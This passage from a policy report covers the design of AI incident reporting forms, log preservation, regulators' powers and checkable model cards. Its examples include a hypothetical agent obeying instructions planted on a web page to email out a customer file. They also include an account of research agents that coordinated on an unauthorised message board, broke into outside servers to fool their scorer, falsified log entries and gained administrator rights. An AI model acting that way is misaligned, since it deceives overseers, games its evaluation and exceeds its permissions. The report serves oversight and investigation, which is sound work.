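Free text lets companies describe events that nobody foresaw. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that these models can produce unanticipated types of incident. Hardly anyone in 2024 would have thought to include a tick-box for agents leaving each other messages on a disused wiki. A company can also tick a box carelessly, or pick the least embarrassing of several that fit.

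Categories make reports easier to compare. An official with 300 narrative reports would have to read every one to count the cases of prompt injection, and a colleague might get a different count. Specific questions also make it harder to omit an awkward fact. Cruise, for example, described its car's collision with a pedestrian but left out that the car then dragged her.

FLARE-AI uses menus for common cases and text boxes for whatever the menus miss. An official incident form could sensibly start with a plain description of what the system did, followed by a few factual questions and then a menu of suspected causes. The factual questions matter most. A reporter can answer "Did the agent read text from outside the company before it acted?" by checking the log, but two honest engineers could disagree about whether the same leak was a "model issue" or a "system issue".

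Small changes in wording can affect what people are willing to write. The experts Longpre and colleagues consulted found the term "real-world incident" confusing, so the form now asks whether harm has already occurred. The field "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the old label seemed to make reporters admit to wrongdoing. Companies that expect a lawsuit will be at least as nervous about appearing to admit fault. To address this, the EU's high-risk draft includes a note that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident, or that the report is complete or accurate. The disclaimer about completeness and accuracy seems a little generous, though the person who submits the report must still affirm that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge.

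### Answers a company does not have yet

Optional fields don't force people to give a definite answer when they are unsure, as required fields do, but a blank is ambiguous. If the insurer leaves the question about outside text blank, the agent may have read none, nobody may have checked, or a lawyer may have advised against answering.

The solution is to require an answer but accept "unknown", as Sidhu and colleagues do with their markers for known, estimated and unknown dates. These markers can change what an official concludes. Suppose the insurer's agent first misbehaved on 3 March and a supplier updated its software on 4 March. The update can't have been the cause if the 3 March date is known, but it could have been if that date is an estimate.

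Cautious companies might mark everything as estimated or unknown if a form offers those options. Some security researchers in the FLARE-AI consultation had asked for an "unknown" option but worried that a form could encourage people to choose it too readily. A designer could make the option slightly inconvenient by requiring anyone who chooses it to enter what they are doing to find out and when they expect an answer. The EU's high-risk draft already has a general question about further investigations, and the Code of Practice calls for signatories to record which information they don't yet have. California's list has neither, although members of the public can use the same portal and are unlikely to know whether an incident involved a company's internal use of its model.

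A company can only guess at the answers to some questions until it has investigated. Sidhu and colleagues give the number of people harmed as an example and suggest making such fields optional or leaving them to a later report. Other questions are vague. They point out that the "end date" on the Commission's forms might mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. The insurer could switch off its agent within an hour while the customer's file stayed in a stranger's inbox indefinitely. Their own template clearly defines the end as the system's return to normal, but a regulator who cares about the customer would also want the date the harm stopped.

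### Attachments and file types

The most direct way to keep evidence is to attach it to the report. Twenty lines of the insurer's activity log would show the planted instructions more reliably than any description. The EU's general-purpose template requires the company to describe the material that shows the model's involvement, but not to send it.

There are decent reasons for that restraint. Logs contain personal data, and an agency that collects them becomes a target for thieves. Some material is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated, and child-safety organisations told Longpre and colleagues that a reporting form could distribute it. FLARE-AI blocks those reports and directs people to the proper authorities. Attachments also take time to read. A newer risk is that the insurer's log would contain the attacker's instructions, and an agency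 that used an AI model to summarise its filings might feed those instructions to that model.

Ezell and colleagues propose that companies include a redacted excerpt of the log in the report and keep the rest. This should work for most incidents. The form could also ask for the session identifiers and a list of the records that exist. Security researchers in the consultation asked for a description box beside each uploaded file, which would spare officials from guessing why the company sent it.

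A report's file type determines whether anyone can search it together with other reports. The Commission issued the general-purpose AI template as PDF and Word files, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). To find which reports mention the same model version, officials may have to open each file and copy out the answer. Sidhu and colleagues want reports in a machine-readable format, partly so that analysts can later sort old incidents into new, finer categories. FLARE-AI produces its reports in JSON, a common text format for data, so that different organisations' software can read them.

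With a dozen frontier developers and few incidents, copying data by hand takes little work, and forcing an unusual event into rigid fields could do more damage than using a Word file. The case for structured data is much stronger for high-risk systems, where thousands of companies may report to authorities in 27 countries. Longpre and colleagues concede that large organisations will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to such a scheme. A web form largely solves that problem, because the company types into ordinary boxes and the agency's server stores the entries as structured data. The form could also reject a report without a model version, which a PDF can't easily do.

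### Linking reports on the same incident

The EU's draft form for high-risk systems has a field for a reference number that the market surveillance authority assigns, which is the kind of shared ID that Sidhu and colleagues propose. But the provider must report to the authority in each country where the incident occurred, so one incident in four countries could have four numbers. The form has fields for where else the provider has reported the incident and under which law, but not for the reference numbers of those reports.

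The gap is wider between the EU's two templates. After the insurer's leak, the insurer might report to a national authority and the model's developer to the AI Office. The insurer's form doesn't name the model, and the developer may not know the insurer's product by name, so the two reports might share only a date. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises companies that fall under both regimes to align their reporting processes where possible. That helps a company that has both duties, but it doesn't link reports from two separate companies. The European Commission asked for examples of how its rules interact with other reporting regimes when it consulted on the draft, so it may yet add a shared number.

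The general-purpose template may not show which stage a report has reached. According to act legal, "one would expect" a field for this, which implies that the published version lacks one. An official with two reports on the same break-out might then have to work out from the dates which supersedes the other. A status box and an ID would help distinguish them and add only two lines to the form.

If an authority gives two leaks the same number because they look alike, someone has to separate the files when the leaks turn out to have different causes. It is safer to give each report series its own number and add a field for the numbers of possibly related incidents, because a wrong guess in that field is easy to delete.

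### How much to ask in the first notice

Many people who have handled an emergency would object to most of these additions. In the first days, the company's engineers are trying to stop the incident, and every question on the form takes someone away from that work. Early answers are often wrong. A long form also gives lawyers more to review, which could delay the warning the regulator most needs. Nobody can finish a root cause analysis in the two days the EU allows for reporting a disruption of critical infrastructure.

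This applies more to questions that call for an explanation than to facts an engineer can look up. The insurer may need weeks to establish why its agent leaked the file, but on the first day it can name the agent, state whether the agent is still running and list the logs it has. The EU's Code divides its nine items roughly this way, but it puts the inputs in the later group with the root cause analysis. In the insurer's case, the input is the most informative fact, and it is available as soon as someone opens the log.

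A first notice for the insurer's leak could look like this, with the follow-up beside it.

| Question | First notice | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still going on? | No, agent switched off | No change |
| Which model and version? | Model name known; version unknown; session ID given | Version, from the model's developer |
| When did it start? | 3 March, estimated | 1 March, known |
| What did the system do? | Emailed one customer's file to an outside address | No change |
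| Had it just read text from outside the company? | Yes | No change |
| Did that text contain instructions? | Unknown, checking | Yes, to send the file |
| What records exist, and when will they be deleted? | Activity log, in 30 days | Kept; excerpt attached |
| What was the suspected cause? | Unknown | Planted instructions |
| When is the next report due? | 17 March | None, final report |

Nine short answers would fit on one page. With the figures from the earlier test, a "yes" to the question about instructions multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, and the company may be able to give that answer long before it will name a cause. Even if the company answers "unknown, checking", the official knows what to ask about on 17 March. These questions suit an agent that leaks data. A stolen model or a biased CV-sorting tool would need different ones, which an online form could show once the company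 chose the type of incident. If lives are at risk, the company should phone before filling in any form. SB 53's 24-hour warning already allows for this.

A weakness of staged reporting is that the later stages may never arrive. California makes them optional, since the developer "may" file an amended report. The four-weekly updates in the AI Office's Code keep pressure on companies to report, but some will contain no news. The EU's high-risk draft lets the company name the date of its next report. That seems the best of the three if the authority also sets a maximum interval, because an official can then sort reports by due date and see which companies are late.

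The same draft also lets a company close its file as "Final (Non-reportable incident)" and give its reasons, a feature other regulators could copy. Under the European Commission's guidance, companies that can't yet judge whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible should file an initial report, which they can later withdraw using this option. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer that suspects its model is deceiving it, but can't yet prove this, has a reason to wait. If California accepted provisional reports, the developer could file at once and withdraw the report if the suspicion proved wrong.

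## Keeping the logs and records behind a report

After the insurer's first notice, an official had 30 days before the activity log disappeared. If nobody copied the log in that time, the insurer could still send its follow-up on schedule, but it could never say whether the text its agent read contained instructions.

Evidence about an AI agent usually disappears for ordinary reasons. Companies delete logs on a schedule to save money and protect their customers. Developers update hosted models, sometimes without telling the businesses that rent them, so a rerun next month may test a different model. An attacker can take down the web page that held their instructions to the agent, and a search tool may return different results the next day. Slow discovery makes these losses more likely. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated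 monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a company learns of an incident only when a customer complains, it may have already deleted the log.

### Three kinds of cause and the records that test them

To decide which records to keep, a designer needs to know what could cause an incident. Ezell and colleagues adapt an approach from aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. Their version for AI agents has three kinds of cause.

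System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the feedback and learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer adds to every conversation) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. An investigator who had only the conversations might have blamed the training data. Even the developer can struggle to identify which system factor caused a problem. After an update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. To test that explanation, an investigator would need a record of every change.

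Contextual factors come from the particular job. The task may be unclear, a tool may be broken or too powerful, or the information may be false or planted. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that offers generic advice because a request limit stops it from opening the order history. An investigator who saw only the advice would suspect a weak model, but the tool's error message would show that the request limit was the cause.

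Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled the information it had. The agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

One incident can have causes of all three kinds. In the insurer's leak, a filter may have failed to catch the planted text, the web page supplied it, and the agent treated it as a request from its user. The developer could improve the filter and the insurer could block the page, so it helps to know about both causes.

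Ezell and colleagues then sort the evidence into three groups, and divide each between the report and the records that companies keep for investigators.

| Evidence | Causes it helps to test | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers |
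| System documentation and access | Mainly system factors | Exact model and system version, link to the model card, non-sensitive settings | Training and test documents, change logs; in severe cases, access to the code and the model |
| Information about tools | Contextual factors | Each tool's name and version, and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, how it got access, any errors |

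In the activity log, the user's prompts and any outside text are evidence only of contextual factors. Unless investigators can rerun the model, they have to find evidence of a cognitive error in the reasoning text, the agent's responses and actions, and the timestamps. A company that keeps its customers' prompts but deletes the records of what its agent did with them therefore loses the more useful part of the log.

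Users have some of the evidence, such as which accounts and permissions they gave an agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask them for these details, as makers of ordinary software do after a crash. The division also assumes that companies will keep the records listed in the last column of the table, but the law requires them to keep only some of these.

### What the law requires companies to keep

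The EU's AI Act has explicit logging rules only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

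Six months would have been long enough for the insurer if the log had contained the right things. Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. A provider of another kind of system could argue that it only needs to log the emails its agent sends, not the text the agent reads. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years, while the minimum for logs is six months. An investigator who arrives in the second year may therefore have the system's full documentation but no record of what it did.

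Article 73 forbids a provider from altering a system before informing the authorities. After that, the provider may alter it without keeping a copy of the old version. A ban on all changes would be dangerous if the system were still doing harm, so a better rule would let the provider fix the system at once, as long as it copied the old version first.

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 tells providers to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents but sets no period for keeping logs. Signatories to the Code of Practice keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. This helps only after a company has recognised an incident. If a company deletes ordinary logs after 30 days and notices an incident 40 days after it happened, the logs from that day are already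 gone.

California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but its section on incidents has no similar rule for logs. New York's incident provision calls for the same short statement as California's and does not require the developer to keep the evidence behind it. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, which may give developers a practical reason to keep more evidence, since an auditor could ask for it.

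In the US, ordinary litigation may do more to preserve logs than any of these laws. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for failing to. This duty probably covers OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in, which led to a lawsuit and official investigations. It is much less likely to cover a near miss that nobody outside the company has heard about.

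### What METR learned from OpenAI's records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that outsiders can learn a lot about that break-in from the underlying records. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and unedited reasoning text from a single agent's run.

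These records changed the explanation of the event. The California Assembly's background paper said that the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, as the benchmark's makers estimate is true of 30–40% of its tasks. A developer relying on the first explanation might respond by guarding the answers better, but after reading the transcripts it would also check that the tasks can be solved.

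METR's evidence covers two of Ezell and colleagues' three kinds of cause fairly well. The impossible tasks and a shared software store, through which supposedly isolated agents noticed each other, were contextual factors. The reasoning text showed poor decisions, since agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. The evidence on system factors is thinner. One OpenAI researcher noted that training the agents to work together might explain why they followed each other's requests, but this was outside the agreed scope.

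The reporting forms ask for only part of what METR used.

| Record | What METR learned from it | Is it on a mandatory form? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages to each other | About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 joined the attack | No; the EU's general-purpose template asks for a description of the evidence |
| Reasoning text | Why agents joined, and that those who wanted to falsify records meant to fool the scorer, not people | Not by name, though "outputs" in the EU template might include it |
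| Instructions | The agents had permission to use only one method | The EU template asks for inputs |
| Model names | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | The EU template asks for the model involved |
| Time of each action | Only an approximate order of events | No; the forms ask for dates of the whole incident |

California's list includes none of these except the date.

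METR also had to find out whether its records were complete. During the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts it had selected, and later about 200 more. METR picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI ran a larger version of the same check and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR estimates that its final set covers a little over 90%.

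The missing transcripts had hidden the role of an agent named "PHASEONE", which had organised much of the work. The name kept appearing in the messages, but METR took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects until the third visit. A regulator that asks a company for "relevant" logs should expect the same problem, even if the company is honest. The regulator would do better to ask for every session that matches a stated search, and then check a random sample as METR did.

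The transcripts still had gaps. They had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the times and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions, but it still couldn't always tell which of two agents had done something first. Some activity was missing because the agents' computing environments had been reset. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the falsified entries METR found were obvious, small-scale tests.

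By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but can't rule it out. A copy made a few days earlier would have removed most of the doubt.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its own researchers, so METR couldn't run it to test whether it would have behaved better with solvable tasks. OpenAI still has the model, so the test remains possible. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour,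 and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### A minimum list of records to preserve

A company should preserve at least eight kinds of record as soon as it suspects an incident, before deciding whether the event is reportable. The table lists them for the insurer's leak.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which other companies' agents run on the same model | Model's developer |
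| System prompt | Whether the agent had standing instructions to email outsiders | Insurer |
| Settings, such as the degree of randomness and which filters were on | Whether a rerun is a fair test | Insurer and developer |
| Full transcript, with any reasoning text | Whether the agent decided to send the file just after it read the planted text | Insurer; perhaps only the developer for the reasoning |
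| Tool calls and their results, with a copy of each page read | What the web page contained that day | Insurer |
| Permissions, and the history of changes to them | Whether the agent should have been able to open the folder | Insurer |
| Timestamps for every action, in one time zone | What happened first | Insurer and developer |
| Integrity hashes | Whether anybody has changed the files since | A separate system or an outside body |

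Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping nearly all of these apart from the hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If OpenAI had hashed the message board every hour and stored the hashes where no agent could reach them, METR could have checked whether the copy from 20 July matched.

A hash can't show that a record was true. The falsified entries in METR's transcripts, for example, would pass a hash check because they were false when the system logged them. To catch this kind of error, an investigator needs a second record from a different source, such as the log of the server that received the agent's request. Where the main log is stored also matters. Some agents edited log files within their reach, but those edits didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which a separate mechanism had produced.

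Sidhu and colleagues propose adding records about the organisation, including the safeguards it had documented, the risks it had accepted and how staff approved changes. In the insurer's case, an approval record might show that the administrator had followed a manager's instruction when setting the permission, so retraining the administrator would achieve very little.

### Privacy, storage and the limits of reasoning text

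Privacy is the best argument against keeping everything. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. Replacing names with codes protects people only partly, because attackers can sometimes still work out who they are. Logs can also contain passwords and trade secrets, which makes a large archive attractive to thieves.

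Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a short default period and extending that period if an investigation is needed. They would also keep logs longer where an incident is more likely or could do more harm, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things with a user's account. This seems about right for customers' data. For a developer's internal tests, the privacy argument for short retention is much weaker, because the "user" is usually a test script. A law could reasonably require frontier developers to keep logs of internal agent tests for a year or more, with extra protection for any personal data the agents pick up from outside.

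A full investigation may be impossible when a customer's agreement bars the developer from storing any data. Ezell and colleagues would restrict who qualifies for such agreements. Alternatively, the customer could keep the log and give the developer only its hash, so that an investigator could later check whether the customer's copy had been altered.

Even long text transcripts need fairly little storage. METR says that most of its transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If the average was five million tokens at four characters each, all 1,300 transcripts would take up about 26 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Screenshots and video need far more space, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has far more sessions to store.

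Reading the logs costs much more. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits in six days because AI agents had to do most of the reading. These agents were unreliable. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. All of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. A regulator should probably use another company's model and have people check a sample of the work.

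A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it is easy to read too much into it. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that this reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the model's answer. They also cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions. If the insurer's agent wrote "the page tells me to send the file, so I will", that would be strong evidence of planted instructions, but the absence of such a statement would be only weak evidence against them. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against the agent's actions. A record of how the developer trained the model would also help to show how far to trust the reasoning.

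### Who can demand the records

For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 21 of the AI Act lets a national authority request the logs that a provider controls. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to documentation and training data, and to source code if other checks have proved insufficient. An authority can use these powers only if it knows that something happened and the logs still exist.

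The Commission has begun to use its powers over general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions under Article 55 for models with systemic risk. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could alert it to records that a developer hasn't mentioned.

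dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in October. Both companies had briefed the Commission in July and promised more information, according to Foo (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, says the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. By late November, Uuk was reporting that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

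On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission may treat the break-outs as failures of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research.

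The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, but a company that says it has deleted the relevant logs may be giving a complete and true one. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order a large platform to retain documents. The AI Act gives it no equally explicit power for general-purpose models, so the Commission would do well to ask the company to preserve its logs and records in its first letter after an incident, and ask its detailed questions later.

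The incident section of California's SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services power to demand logs, but the attorney general can subpoena documents in an investigation. A company will answer a subpoena, or a demand from the Federal Trade Commission, through its lawyers. This is appropriate when an official wants to prove a violation, but probably slow when other developers need a warning.

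METR had no legal power to demand anything. OpenAI invited METR's investigators, set the dates and topics with them, and could redact any information not already public. It also let them quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report. METR says that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that the report discloses any other redactions important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

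A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called its terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making investigations compulsory for incidents above a set severity. Compulsion could reduce cooperation, because a company under legal orders might offer only what the order requires. METR's team, working by invitation, spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and obtained extra datasets several times, though not everything it asked for. But an invited investigator depends on the company's goodwill, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to invite one.

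The EU could try a middle course under Article 92 of the AI Act, which allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, with access to its source code if necessary. If the Act covers unreleased models, experts with that access could rerun a model such as the one OpenAI has locked away. They would still need the transcripts to find out what its agents did in July.

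## Writing model cards and safety reports that can be checked

Few people will ever have the access METR had at OpenAI. Everyone else has to judge a model's safety from what its developer publishes, mostly in the model card.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed this format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a short document that broke down its results by group and condition, such as the age and sex of the people in a photograph. One of their examples was a smile detector that wrongly detected smiles on older men far more often than on other people, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. A buyer could use such a card to work out whether the product suited their own customers.

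Cards for frontier models still contain some results of this kind, such as results by language. But the tests for dangerous abilities and the developer's conclusion about them now matter most to a regulator. Readers can't repeat most of those tests, so they need enough detail to decide whether the conclusion follows from the results.

### What the law requires

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, every frontier developer's transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. This information doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their published safety frameworks.

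The law doesn't define "summary", so a developer that wrote "we assessed biological risk and found it acceptable" would arguably have summarised both the assessment and its result. The ban on misleading statements gives some protection, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An official would need the underlying results to show that a statement was unreasonable.

The confidential summaries of risk from internal use have even less of a format. Developers send them through the same Cal OES portal as incident reports, but the law doesn't say what they must contain. If a developer writes "risk from internal use remains low" every quarter, the state can't tell from the summaries whether the developer reran its tests each time on a stronger model or repeated January's answer all year. The duty also covers only "any assessment" the developer has made, so a quarter without one might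 produce no summary. Cal OES could tell these cases apart by asking which models the assessment covered, when the newest test took place, and what has changed since the last summary.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to disclose much more, at least to the regulator. A signatory must give the AI Office a model report that justifies releasing the model and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report covers the relevant test results, how the company drew out the model's abilities, any available comparisons with people and earlier versions, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model had refused half the questions in a test, five random samples would include at least one refusal 97% of the time. If it had refused one in twenty, they would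 include one only 23% of the time. Five samples can therefore reveal that a test was badly run, but they are too few to confirm its score.

The public sees less than the AI Office, because a signatory publishes a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive material. The AI Office could therefore hold good evidence that the outside experts most likely to notice a problem have never seen, as the FDA once did.

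Two other EU documents describe how a company built its model. The model documentation form includes the model's size, training process and energy use. The Commission's template for the public summary of training data covers where the data came from. For data from websites, a developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from each. Smaller companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

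If a developer collected text from two million domains, the list would name only 200,000 of them. That is probably fine for a newspaper publisher, whose site is large, but it doesn't help someone check whether the developer kept laboratory methods for dangerous viruses out of the training data, because those might come from a few small sites. A longer list would be hard to use, but the developer could run a web page where anyone could enter a domain and see whether text was collected from it.

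| Document | Who receives it | What it contains about safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | From large developers, summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Cal OES, in confidence | A summary, with no set contents |
| EU model report | AI Office | Results, methods, comparisons and random samples |
| Public version of the EU model report | The public, where necessary | A high-level description |
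| EU model documentation form | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request | Little; it describes the model and its training |
| EU training-data summary | The public | Nothing; it describes sources of data |

### From test results to one published sentence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is detailed enough for readers to trace a safety claim back to its tests. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic has since released version 5.2. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as though it could. A model crosses CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In the executive summary,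 Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 "falls short" of CB-2.

The data behind that sentence include the model's answers to a puzzle about RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. The model received RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, then had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. This skill is useful in medicine and also for making a pathogen more dangerous. The model made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded the answers. For comparison, it had results from 57 people at the top end of the US job market for this work, who spent at most two to three hours on the puzzle.

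Mythos 5.1 did notably well on both of the automated tests that Anthropic chose for CB-2. In one, Anthropic counted a result as notable if the model's average beat 75% of the people, and set a second benchmark at the best person's score. The model passed the first benchmark on both prediction and design. On prediction, it also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person's score. In the other test, the model judged which altered virus shells would assemble properly and, using reasoning alone, outperformed a specialised protein model.

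The opposite conclusion was based largely on tests with people. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading one. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers also reported that the model rarely offered new ideas, produced over-optimistic plans, and made errors that only an expert would catch.

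One exercise fits the conclusion less well. Five teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, which seems close to what CB-2 is meant to detect. The card doesn't describe any team that worked without the model, so the generalists might have done well anyway. However, seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which is some evidence against that.

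To reach a verdict, Anthropic had to compare these results with a threshold that isn't defined by a score. It calls the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient", which is fair, since designing RNA is a small part of making a weapon. It lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying, including poor strategic judgement and unreliable accounts of other people's research. Anthropic doesn't say in the card how much the model would have to improve in these areas to reach the threshold.

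Someone who reads only the published sentence misses at least six details, and its wording would be the same even if any of them had been very different.

| Detail | What the card reports | What the same sentence could have concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Eight on the RNA task | A single attempt |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Two hours of tool use and a million tokens | No tools and a five-minute limit |
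| Comparison group | 57 skilled people on the RNA task | Undergraduates, or nobody |
| Model version | Final version for the automated CB-2 tests; an earlier one without safeguards for most work with experts | A version that refused to answer |
| Contrary results | Notable scores on both automated tests; a strong generalist team | None, or many more |
| Who decided | "We" | A unanimous panel, or one executive who overruled it |

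Even with the full card, a reader who stops at the summary of findings can get the model version wrong. There, Anthropic says that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that it used several snapshots, including an earlier "helpful-only" one, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it relies on were more pronounced in that earlier version, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence.

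The effort to draw out the model's ability is also hard to judge. In a variant of the RNA task, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model to learn from, and it improved on every measure. The card gives no result for a run with the extra time and tokens but without the reports, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the added effort alone.

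Small changes in wording can also be difficult to interpret. Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5 and for Mythos 5.1, which it found modestly more capable. In the Mythos 5 card it called the verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", but in the Mythos 5.1 card it described "some uncertainty". Anthropic may have grown more confident, or it may have worded the same view differently. In its card for the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model would give "limited" help to people who can't already make such weapons, which could mean almost anything short of full instructions. If every card used the same defined scale of confidence, readers could follow the change from one model to the next.

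### What reviewers have found

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of tracing into a checklist. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 questions about how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. The questions cover why the test matters, how the developer built and graded it, how the developer drew out the model's ability, how the model and people scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a poor test with a full description would do well. That seems right, because a reader could then see that the test was poor.

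Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three met to resolve differences, and the companies could object to the results. Overall, 16 of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report. Each report's best result on a single test was well below that, at 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

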